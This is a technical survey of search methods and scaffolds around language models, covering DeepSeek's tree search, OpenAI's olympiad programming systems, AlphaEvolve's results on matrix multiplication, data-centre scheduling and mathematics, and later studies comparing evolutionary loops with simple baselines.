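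A reasoning model can search over the course of a call even if no single forward pass does. If it tries two approaches within one call and keeps the better one, it does explicit search by the same standard as a script that does so. This would change the verdict on the model in the parcel-packing script, which failed the strictest definition of an optimizer only on the assumption that it did not compare alternatives.

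### DeepSeek's attempt with tree search

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), following the example of AlphaGo and AlphaZero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the researchers prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could branch on them. They then used MCTS to find answers to a collection of problems, with a trained value model evaluating the unfinished reasoning. They hoped to improve the model repeatedly with the results of its own search, as AlphaZero had done in chess.

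DeepSeek's search ran into two problems. First, it had too many options to consider, because a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, whereas a chess position offers a few dozen legal moves. Second, the value model guides every step, so its errors affect everything the search produces, and DeepSeek could not train one accurate enough to keep the improvement going.

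DeepSeek had a similar experience with process reward models, partly because it is hard to define what a step is in general reasoning. These models were good at re-ranking finished answers and could help guide a search, but their benefit during large-scale training did not justify the extra computation.

DeepSeek reported that MCTS can improve a language model's answers when a good value model is already available, but that using MCTS to improve the model itself remained unsolved. Its attempt was not a controlled comparison. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that DeepSeek says only that the attempt took place early in the project, not whether it came before or after R1-Zero.

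*DeepSearch* (2025), from another group, had more success at a much smaller scale. It added tree search to the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95% on tests of mathematical reasoning, a record for its size, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This suggests that the obstacle was not fundamental, though the result may not carry over to models as large as DeepSeek's.

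### One olympiad, two ways of choosing programs

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* provides the most direct evidence on whether a model that can search in its own text still needs a hand-built scaffold. It compares two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Each problem is divided into subtasks worth separate points, with 600 points available across all six, and entrants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. A gold medal took about 360 points.

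The first system, o1-ioi, entered the contest under the same ten-hour limit as the human contestants. It was a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with further reinforcement learning on programming, inside a scaffold much like AlphaCode's. The scaffold worked as follows:

1. It split each problem into subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each one (the paper's account of the contest itself gives 10,000 per problem).
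2. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask. The scaffold kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of the checkers accepted.
3. It clustered the sampled programs by their outputs on these inputs, as AlphaCode had done.
4. It ranked the clusters with a learned scoring function, with deductions for failed tests and for programs already submitted from the same cluster. OpenAI had tuned the weights on problems from earlier years.
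5. It submitted the best program from the best cluster, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down. Once it had solved a subtask, it dropped any program for a harder version that gave different outputs on the easier one.

The second system used o3, a later model with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 that used the most computation.

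| System | Samples | How the scaffold chose | Submissions allowed per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | Hand-built procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection needed | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 1,024 | Most computation used | 50 | 395.64 |

The hand-built selection procedure added 57 points, little more than a quarter of the 206 that perfect selection from the same samples would have added. The samples included the programs needed for a gold medal, but the procedure failed to identify them, and the system finished in the 49th percentile. o3 passed the gold threshold with a tenth of the samples and a much cruder selection rule.

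In this comparison, a better model with a simple scaffold beat a weaker one with a complicated scaffold. o3 also had newer training data and was tested after the contest was over, though OpenAI states that the contest took place after the end of the training data and that a search found no trace of the problems in it. The paper reports no run of o3 with the complicated scaffold, so the comparison doesn't show whether o3 would have gained from it.

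o3 also used an outer search, in the form of sample and filter. A program sampled 1,024 answers, ranked them by the amount of reasoning in each, and submitted the top 50. The official judge then counted the best result on each subtask. Keeping 50 of 1,024 answers amounts to about 4.4 bits of selection, compared with 7.6 bits for keeping 50 of 10,000.

The same paper has a finer breakdown from Codeforces, the contest site on which DeepMind tested AlphaCode. Ratings there work like those in chess.

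| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which does not reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Selection added 407 points to o1-ioi, of which 285 came from the simple filter and 122 from all the clustering and ranking. Going from the full o1-ioi system to o3 added 510. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 was larger than either, at 865 points, but these are also different models, so reasoning may not account for all of it.

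#### A checker that the model writes for itself

OpenAI attributes o3's success partly to strategies that arose in training. When it is hard to tell whether a fast program is right, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple enough to trust, then runs both on small random inputs and compares their outputs. In one example, it compared the two programs on strings of the letters a and b, of every length from one to four, and all the tests passed.

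The hand-built procedure had also used test inputs that the model wrote. It clustered programs that agreed on these inputs and lowered the ranking of programs that made errors on them. But as in AlphaCode, clusters can mislead if many samples share a mistake. Comparing the samples with a slow program can expose the mistake if the slow program is correct.

When o3 tests a program, the model proposes the program and decides whether to revise it, but an ordinary computer runs it, so part of the evidence comes from outside the model. o3's reasoning therefore combines search in text with the kind of external checking that scaffolds provide. A user who sees only one prompt and one answer may not notice that a program ran.

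Learned strategies also help when there are no public tests, which hand-built filters like AlphaCode's require. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 larger programming projects without public tests, o1-preview completed about 10% more of the tasks on the first try than GPT-4o, and o1 added another 3%, reaching 63.92%.

### Outer loops around reasoning models

Developers kept building scaffolds after o3. In October 2025, NVIDIA researchers described GenCluster in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. GenCluster uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, to generate 5,000 programs for each subtask. It then clusters the programs by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits programs from them in turn. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI, which no one had done before with an open-weight model.

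The method is close to the one that o3 had supposedly made unnecessary. Its developers may have used it because they had a weaker model and plenty of computation. A scaffold can make up part of the difference between models, and people without access to the best model are the most likely to want one.

NVIDIA's later system, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), added feedback. It generates up to 2,000 candidates for each subtask, in up to 50 rounds of 40. Each round's prompt includes the official judge's verdicts on earlier submissions and lessons from subtasks the system has already solved in the same problem. The verdicts give the model some information about the hidden tests that it can't get by checking its own work.

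Once feedback is available, a scaffold has to choose between starting afresh and improving an earlier attempt. Repeated sampling always starts afresh. Standard MCTS does both, but usually with a fixed number of branches at each node. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) introduced Adaptive Branching MCTS, which makes the choice at every node based on the scores so far. For example, if six attempts at a program have all failed every test, it is probably better to start afresh, but if one passes nine tests out of ten, it makes more sense to revise that one.

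This method consistently outperformed both repeated sampling and standard MCTS on difficult coding and engineering tasks, using leading models of the time. The scores came from outside the model, for instance from running the code. That fits the earlier tree search experiments, where the evaluator's accuracy largely determined whether the search was worth the extra computation.

Putting a loop around a model that already searches also has practical advantages. A model generates the tokens in a chain of reasoning one at a time, but a scaffold can run a thousand chains at once. An early mistake is also more likely to affect the rest of its own chain than to appear in the others.

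### Open problems and single prompts

By 2026 the strongest models could solve research problems in mathematics, and it became harder for outsiders to tell how much search went into an answer. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) assembled 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the leading models they tested solved fewer than 10%, but GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three solutions new to mathematics.

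Many of these problems ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal. The prompt gives at most five significant figures, while the evaluator compares up to 20 digits. A model can therefore search for formulas as it reasons and test them against the figures it has. A wrong formula that matches those five has only about a 1 in 10^15 chance of matching the other 15, so chance matches are hardly a concern even after an enormous search. Wang and colleagues still treat a match as a strong conjecture rather than a proof. They also need a second language model to reject answers that use forbidden shortcuts, such as numerical integration, and this check is less certain.

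The largest release came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven.

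A single prompt means that no person steered the work after the start, which is a large change from FunSearch, where people wrote a skeleton and an evaluator for every problem. But the computation behind that prompt can be one long chain of reasoning, many chains from which a program picks the best, or a model that runs code and calls other models. These all look the same to the person who typed the prompt, and the published counts of problems, prompts and papers do not distinguish between them. Dividing the credit between the model and a loop around it would require knowing how many tokens and separate attempts went into each problem, including the roughly 3,600 without a reported result.

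About 45% of the papers came with formal proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). A proof checker can verify that code however the model found the proof, so readers need only make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the other papers, people or other models have to check the argument by reading it.

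## 2025: AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved one short function inside a skeleton that people had written. Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files, and the programs it evolves can carry out searches of their own. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) used it to find mathematical objects, faster ways to multiply matrices, and savings in Google's data centres.

The user supplies a complete initial program and an evaluator, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. The initial program can be as crude as a few functions that return constants. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. Everything else stays fixed, like FunSearch's skeleton.

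### One turn of the loop

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The scaffold first samples a parent program from the program database, along with others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, which in this example are accuracies of 86.2% for the parent and 79.6% for an earlier program. The prompt can also include the output of earlier runs and background supplied by users, such as equations or research papers.

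The model replies with a short explanation and an edit. In the example it suggests a larger network, with six blocks of layers instead of three, and a different training algorithm. The edit consists of search-and-replace blocks, each with the exact lines to remove and the new lines. The scaffold applies the edit, so the model doesn't have to write out hundreds of unchanged lines. If the program is very short, the model can rewrite all of it.

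The evaluator can then run the new program through tests of rising difficulty, stopping if it does badly. Suppose the first test takes a minute, the full test takes ten hours, and 5% of programs pass the first. Testing 1,000 programs then takes about 517 hours instead of 10,000. But a program that does badly on an easier test is dropped even if it would have done well on the hardest ones.

Finally, the scaffold stores the program with its scores and output. The database combines a grid that keeps the best program of each kind, as in MAP-Elites, with separate islands, as in FunSearch. Many turns run at once, so a slow evaluation doesn't hold up the others. The scaffold can also evolve part of the prompt. A model writes extra instructions, and the scaffold keeps them in a second database.

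Users can score programs on several measures at once, such as speed and accuracy. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when only one measure mattered. They suggest this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the model sees more varied examples.

AlphaEvolve uses two models to generate edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces most of the ideas, while the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro provides occasional, higher-quality suggestions.

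Novikov and colleagues compare typical runs of the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Also background and feedback |

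AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where earlier systems needed millions, but it doesn't necessarily use less computation. It can spend about 100 compute-hours testing one program, and at that rate a thousand programs take 100,000 compute-hours. Better models probably explain part of the drop in samples. Another likely reason is that each candidate program can do much more when it runs.

### Evolving programs that search

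AlphaEvolve can look for a mathematical object in several ways. It can evolve a direct description of the object, a function that constructs it, as FunSearch did, or a program that searches for it within a time limit. It can also evolve objects and search programs together. Novikov and colleagues suspect that evolving a function suits symmetric objects, which tend to have short descriptions, and that evolving a search program suits irregular ones.

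*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the choice with a graph problem. The task is to connect 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating any triangles or cycles of length four. An ordinary local search adds or removes one edge at a time and keeps the changes that help. Calling a language model takes far longer than changing an edge, so a loop that gets one graph per call may test thousands or millions of times fewer graphs in the same time.

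That is acceptable if the best object has a short description in code, as it does in this problem. But if the best object is irregular and scoring is quick, ordinary search is hard to beat because it is so fast. In that case, the model can write the search program. The evaluator runs each program for a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds.

If testing one construction takes a tenth of a millisecond, a program given 1,000 seconds can test ten million constructions. After a thousand model calls, the scaffold has compared a thousand programs, which together may have tested ten billion constructions.

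Each new program tries to improve the best construction that earlier programs found. Programs that make large changes tend to work best early on, and those that make fine adjustments tend to work best later. The final object often comes from a chain of different programs, perhaps none of which could have found it from scratch. One disadvantage is that people may not be able to explain how the search reached its answer, though they can still study the object itself.

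An assurance that the model does no search would be even less informative here than it was for the parcel-packing script, because the scaffold would still compare programs and the programs would still compare constructions. Nobody has to design the programs' search in advance, because the model writes it and selection improves it. *Thought of Search* had already shown that a model can write a good search program for a simple puzzle. AlphaEvolve applied the idea to problems where nobody knew which search would work.

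### From 49 multiplications to 48

The result that attracted most attention was a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For example, one entry of the product is

c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂

Strassen's method calculates p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, which add up to c₁₂. Computing c₁₂ alone still takes two multiplications, but the method also uses p₁ to compute c₂₂ and p₂ to compute c₁₁. Reusing products this way saves one multiplication overall.

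A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside each block takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. A method for 4 × 4 matrices can be repeated on larger ones in the same way, so the saving from removing one multiplication grows with the size of the matrix. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which need six levels of repetition, a method with 49 multiplications takes 13.8 billion in total and one with 48 takes 12.2 billion.

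#### Multiplication as a decomposition

To search for such methods, researchers describe matrix multiplication by a three-dimensional table of numbers, or tensor. Each matrix has 16 entries, so the table T has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. The cell T_ijk is 1 if the product of entry i of the first matrix and entry j of the second is part of entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. A method with R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing the table as

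T_ijk = Σ_r u_ri × v_rj × w_rk, with r running from 1 to R

For multiplication r, the numbers u_ri and v_rj are the coefficients of the two combinations of entries to multiply, and w_rk is the multiple of their product to add to entry k of the answer. With R = 48, there are 2,304 unknown numbers and 4,096 equations.

A standard solver starts with random values, measures how far the sum is from T, and adjusts the values to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve started with a human-supplied solver of this kind and evolved it. The evaluator ran each version from many random starts and rounded the values to integers or half-integers, so that an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one.

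The score depended on the smallest number of multiplications a solver achieved and on the share of starts that achieved it. Including the share rewarded improvements that made a solver more reliable before it broke any record. Without it, the score would often have stayed the same for many rounds, as it did in the four-bit example.

Novikov and colleagues print an evolved solver that took 15 mutations to develop. It starts with smaller random values, adds noise, penalizes large values, gradually pulls values towards integers or half-integers, and occasionally replaces values with random ones. Many of these techniques are familiar in machine learning, but someone would still have had to choose them, combine them and tune their settings.

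The evolved solver also has a different objective from the loop. It minimizes an error that includes the new penalties, while the evaluator rewards fewer multiplications and more successful starts. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a similar arrangement, where one optimizer produces another with a different objective. In AlphaEvolve, people can read the solver's objective in its code, and the exact check rejects any wrong decomposition.

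The table shows some of the results.

| Matrices | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14 of 54 sizes and matched it for 38. It presumably fell short on the other two. The 48-step method came from a simple starting program. For some other sizes, the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting code.

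#### Earlier methods with fewer steps

Novikov and colleagues describe the 48-step method as the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years. A footnote adds that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that nobody can apply them repeatedly to larger matrices. The simplest of these methods depend on the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ is the same for every entry in a row of the answer and b₁b₂ is the same for every entry in a column. For 4 × 4 matrices, this takes 32 multiplications for the first term and 8 for each of the others, or 48 in total. *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (Rosowski, 2019) gives a formula that needs 46. An earlier method also needs 46, but it requires dividing by two.

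The identity works only if a₂b₂ = b₂a₂. That holds for ordinary numbers but generally not for matrices, so these methods fail when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Rosowski found related methods that work on blocks, but their formula gives 58 multiplications for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve's method doesn't rely on changing the order of multiplication, so it works at every level of recursion.

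Another earlier result gives stronger reason to doubt AlphaEvolve's claim to be first. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) notes that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result in a November 2024 paper. Kaporin used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method, so a good solver could apparently reach 48 multiplications without a language model to improve it. The two multiplication algorithms seem to be different, however. Dumas and colleagues cite later work that found no way to rewrite Kaporin's without complex numbers.

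#### What people have found since

AlphaEvolve's method also used complex numbers, which are awkward in most practical programs. Dumas and colleagues used a symmetry of matrix multiplication to convert it into a method with only rational coefficients, which works in any number system that allows division by two. The main exception is arithmetic modulo 2, where DeepMind's AlphaTensor had found a method with 47 multiplications in 2022.

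In October 2026 the record for ordinary numbers was still 48 multiplications, but Dumas, Pernet and colleagues had reduced the number of other operations, such as additions, from 315 to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026). With 315 other operations, the 48-multiplication method, applied recursively, would need fewer operations in total than the standard Strassen-Winograd method only for matrices with more than 10^17 rows. The reduction to 204 lowered that threshold to about a million rows, so most of the progress towards a useful method came after AlphaEvolve had finished.

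Researchers have also improved some of AlphaEvolve's other results with *flip graphs*, a kind of local search that rewrites two terms of a decomposition at a time. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) started from AlphaEvolve's methods and reduced the number of multiplications for 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 matrices from 90 to 89. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) reported improvements for 207 matrix sizes.

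Flip-graph search is hard to apply to the 48-step method. A flip needs two terms that share a factor, and *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) checked all 3,384 possible cases in a family of related methods and found no such pair. A search that starts from any of these methods therefore can't make a first move.

### Switching off the parts

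Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components on the search for matrix decompositions and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

| Part removed | What the system did instead | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the original program every time | Both |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Both |
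| Evolved prompts | Used only prompts written by people | Matrices |
| Full-file evolution | Let the model change only the solver's loss function | Matrices |
| Strong model | Used one small model for every edit | Matrices |

Removing any of these parts made the results significantly worse, and feedback clearly helped, as it did with FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues plot the results as curves averaged over three runs but give no figures for the size of each effect.

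This comparison doesn't show how elaborate the loop has to be, though, because the version without evolution could not use any earlier result. A fairer test would compare the database with a simple script that always gives the model the best program so far. The effect of the small model is easier to interpret. AlphaEvolve gained from larger models and FunSearch did not, so AlphaEvolve's performance seems to depend more on the generator.

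### Savings at Google

AlphaEvolve's largest reported saving came from a rule a few lines long. Google's data centres assign each computing job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory but still has free processors, those processors go to waste. The rule considers the share c of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and the share m of its free memory. It gives the machine the score

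−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule gives higher scores to machines where the job would use similar shares of the free processor capacity and free memory. A machine scores −2.4 if the job would use 20% of each, and −5.8 if it would use 10% of the free processor capacity and 50% of the free memory. Among balanced machines, the emptier one scores higher, which is the opposite of best fit, the starting point for FunSearch's bin-packing rule.

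An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved this rule from the one Google was using, evaluating candidates with a simulator of past workloads. The new rule also did better on recent workloads that the search had not used, so Google applied it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The risk was low because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduling system has already found suitable. Google chose it over a trained neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

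Other applications affected AI training and hardware:

- For an operation used in training Gemini, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces. The operation became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.
- In an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, but software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.
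- AlphaEvolve made a widely used attention routine 32% faster for one model, and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The evaluator tested each change on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of the models that generate its candidates. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and estimate that each round of improvement takes months. Even ten successive reductions of 1% would shorten training by less than 10%.

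### Sixty-seven mathematics problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and beat it for about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve fitted 593 spheres around a central one, where the record had been 592. For a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

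Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the study to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. New records are better evidence of discovery than matches, since a model's training data may include the known solution. But many of the known solutions may be the best possible, in which case no system can improve on them.

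Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours. Georgiev and colleagues consider this the main advantage, because it lets mathematicians try many related problems without building a new program for each. They accept that experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

#### From examples to a proof

For most problems, AlphaEvolve ran in *search mode*, in which it evolves search programs for a problem of one fixed size. In *generalizer mode*, it evolves a program that must construct a good solution for any size n, and the evaluator scores the program on a range of sizes. Generalizer mode is harder, but it produces a general pattern that people can try to understand and prove.

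The best example is the finite-field Kakeya problem, where the aim is to find a small set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. Each point is a list of numbers from a finite number system, such as the integers modulo a prime. AlphaEvolve found a program that gives a general construction. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. Another system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

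The proof was needed because AlphaEvolve's evaluator can test only a limited number of sizes, and a program could pass every test and still fail on an untested size. The proof checker rules this out, at least for this construction. AlphaEvolve's construction for a related problem, about Nikodym sets, inspired a separate paper by Tao.

#### Cheap models and expensive ones

Georgiev and colleagues compared two models on a problem in analysis whose solutions are quick to score. The stronger model cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. In 20 runs with the stronger model and 50 with the cheaper one, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result. If the calls are of similar length, it did so for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price. Running the cheaper model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published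 record, and cost a few dollars in model fees.

This did not work on the harder Nikodym problem, where the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. But some runs with the strongest model did better when a cheaper model made occasional suggestions, perhaps because it tried different approaches.

The researchers also varied the number of parallel processes from 2 to 20. With 20, AlphaEvolve broke the record much sooner but used more model calls in total. Parallel processes can't use each other's unfinished results, which may explain the extra calls.

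#### Where it failed

AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result on some problems. Georgiev and colleagues found that it works best when the score changes smoothly, so that a slightly better construction gets a slightly better score, and that it sometimes does poorly otherwise. FunSearch had the same limitation, and evolving whole search programs did not remove it.

### Uses that Google reported in 2026

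A year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further applications. The figures are the company's own.

| Application | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants |
| Electricity grids | A neural network found workable solutions to 88% of problems, up from 14% |
| Simulating molecules on a quantum processor | Circuits with a tenth of the previous error |
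| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra writing to storage |
| Training a large model at the payments company Klarna | Twice the speed |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |

Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing cache memory, work that had previously taken people months. Most of the other figures compare a system before and after AlphaEvolve changed it. They don't separate the effect of the evolutionary loop from the effect of using a strong model for the same job, so they are better evidence that the tool is useful than of why it works.

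Outside customers can now run AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, Google's computers store the programs and call the models, while the customer's computers fetch each new program, test it, and send back scores and comments. The customer is therefore responsible for the quality of the evaluator.

A customer can combine two models and set how often the service uses each. One run can last up to seven days and produce up to 100,000 programs, with at most 30 in progress at a time. A run can reach that maximum only if each program takes no more than about three minutes, including testing. Search programs that run for 1,000 seconds each would lower the limit to about 18,000.

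Between the end of June and the end of October 2026, Google changed the default model three times, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a version of Gemini 4. A customer who repeats an old experiment with the default settings may therefore get better results even if the evaluator hasn't changed. To find out whether a change in the settings had helped, the customer would need to keep the model the same. Google Cloud advises customers to use continuous scores instead of pass-or-fail results.

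## Late 2025 to 2026: testing what the loop adds

AlphaEvolve's developers found that it did worse without evolution, but they did not compare it with a simple loop that also reuses earlier results. Outsiders could not run that comparison because the code is private. By late 2025, open-source systems had made similar tests possible. OpenEvolve follows AlphaEvolve's design closely. ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to use fewer samples, partly by rejecting programs that resemble earlier ones and by learning which of several models to call. CodeEvolve adds further ways to refine and combine programs.

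### Two baselines with very little scaffold

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. *Independent sampling*, a plain sample-and-filter method, draws up to 2,000 programs from one fixed prompt and keeps the best. *Sequential conditioned sampling* draws 20 programs per generation. After the first generation, the prompt includes three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran successfully, along with their scores. The method runs six separate trials of ten generations each. The model can see the scores, but the scaffold uses them only to choose the best program at the end.

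Every method used a budget of $20 per problem, the same prompt with minimal background, and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. ShinkaEvolve mixed three of these models and ran for 500 to 800 generations. The baselines used only the strongest model.

| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
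| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Distance ratio for 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
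| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won on four and lost on three. ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery therefore had no clear advantage over sequential sampling, but it had some over independent sampling, which uses no feedback. The baselines took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve about ten, because many independent programs can be tested at once.

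ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, which seriously weakens the comparison. In a separate test with the same minimal prompt, it found its best circle packing in one run out of three, so a single run is weak evidence of its typical performance. The budget was also small. On the kissing number, the baselines beat ShinkaEvolve with 438 spheres against 402, but both were far below 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more background knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold at higher budgets, and cite later work on theorem proving in which a very simple pipeline competed with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. The kissing number results are a good reason to doubt that this holds for every problem.

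Another test used ten programming tasks that require good approximate solutions to hard optimization problems. With 50 programs per task, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Fifty programs may be too few for a system that relies on accumulating improvements.

### What people decide before the search starts

The uncertainty inequality gave every method the same answer, so Gideoni and colleagues changed the problem instead of the search. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. If the function is never negative beyond a distance A from zero, and its transform is never negative beyond a distance B, then for functions of a certain kind A × B cannot fall below some constant C. Any example function therefore gives an upper bound on C. The candidates have the form

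f(x) = exp(−πx²) × Σ_n α_n H_4n(√(2π) x)

where the H_4n are fixed polynomials and the program chooses the coefficients α_n. These functions equal their own transforms, so the bound is simply A².

With four coefficients, AlphaEvolve and the other methods had all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from searching within the old formulation. Restricting a problem had the reverse effect. When circle radii were capped at 0.1, every method got stuck at the same packing, with a total radius of 2.514.

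People can also change what kind of program they ask for. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) asked the model for three functions instead of a complete solver: one creates a starting arrangement, one improves it, and one disturbs it. Fixed code then uses a standard optimization method called basin hopping, repeatedly disturbing and improving the arrangement and keeping the result if it is no worse. The test was to pack 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The three functions led to a side length of 3.9245, compared with 3.9296 when the same evolutionary loop evolved complete solvers and 3.9301 from AlphaEvolve earlier. The evolved functions also set records for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons without further evolution, whereas the best complete solver produced overlapping hexagons when tried with more of them.

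Hints in the prompt are a less visible way to help a system. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, along with advice to use optimization routines and put larger circles near the centre. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs, compared with one of three without the hints. Three runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that comparisons between systems with different prompts are unreliable. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because ShinkaEvolve's developers had written them to prevent mistakes particular to ShinkaEvolve.

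### Choosing agents by noisy scores

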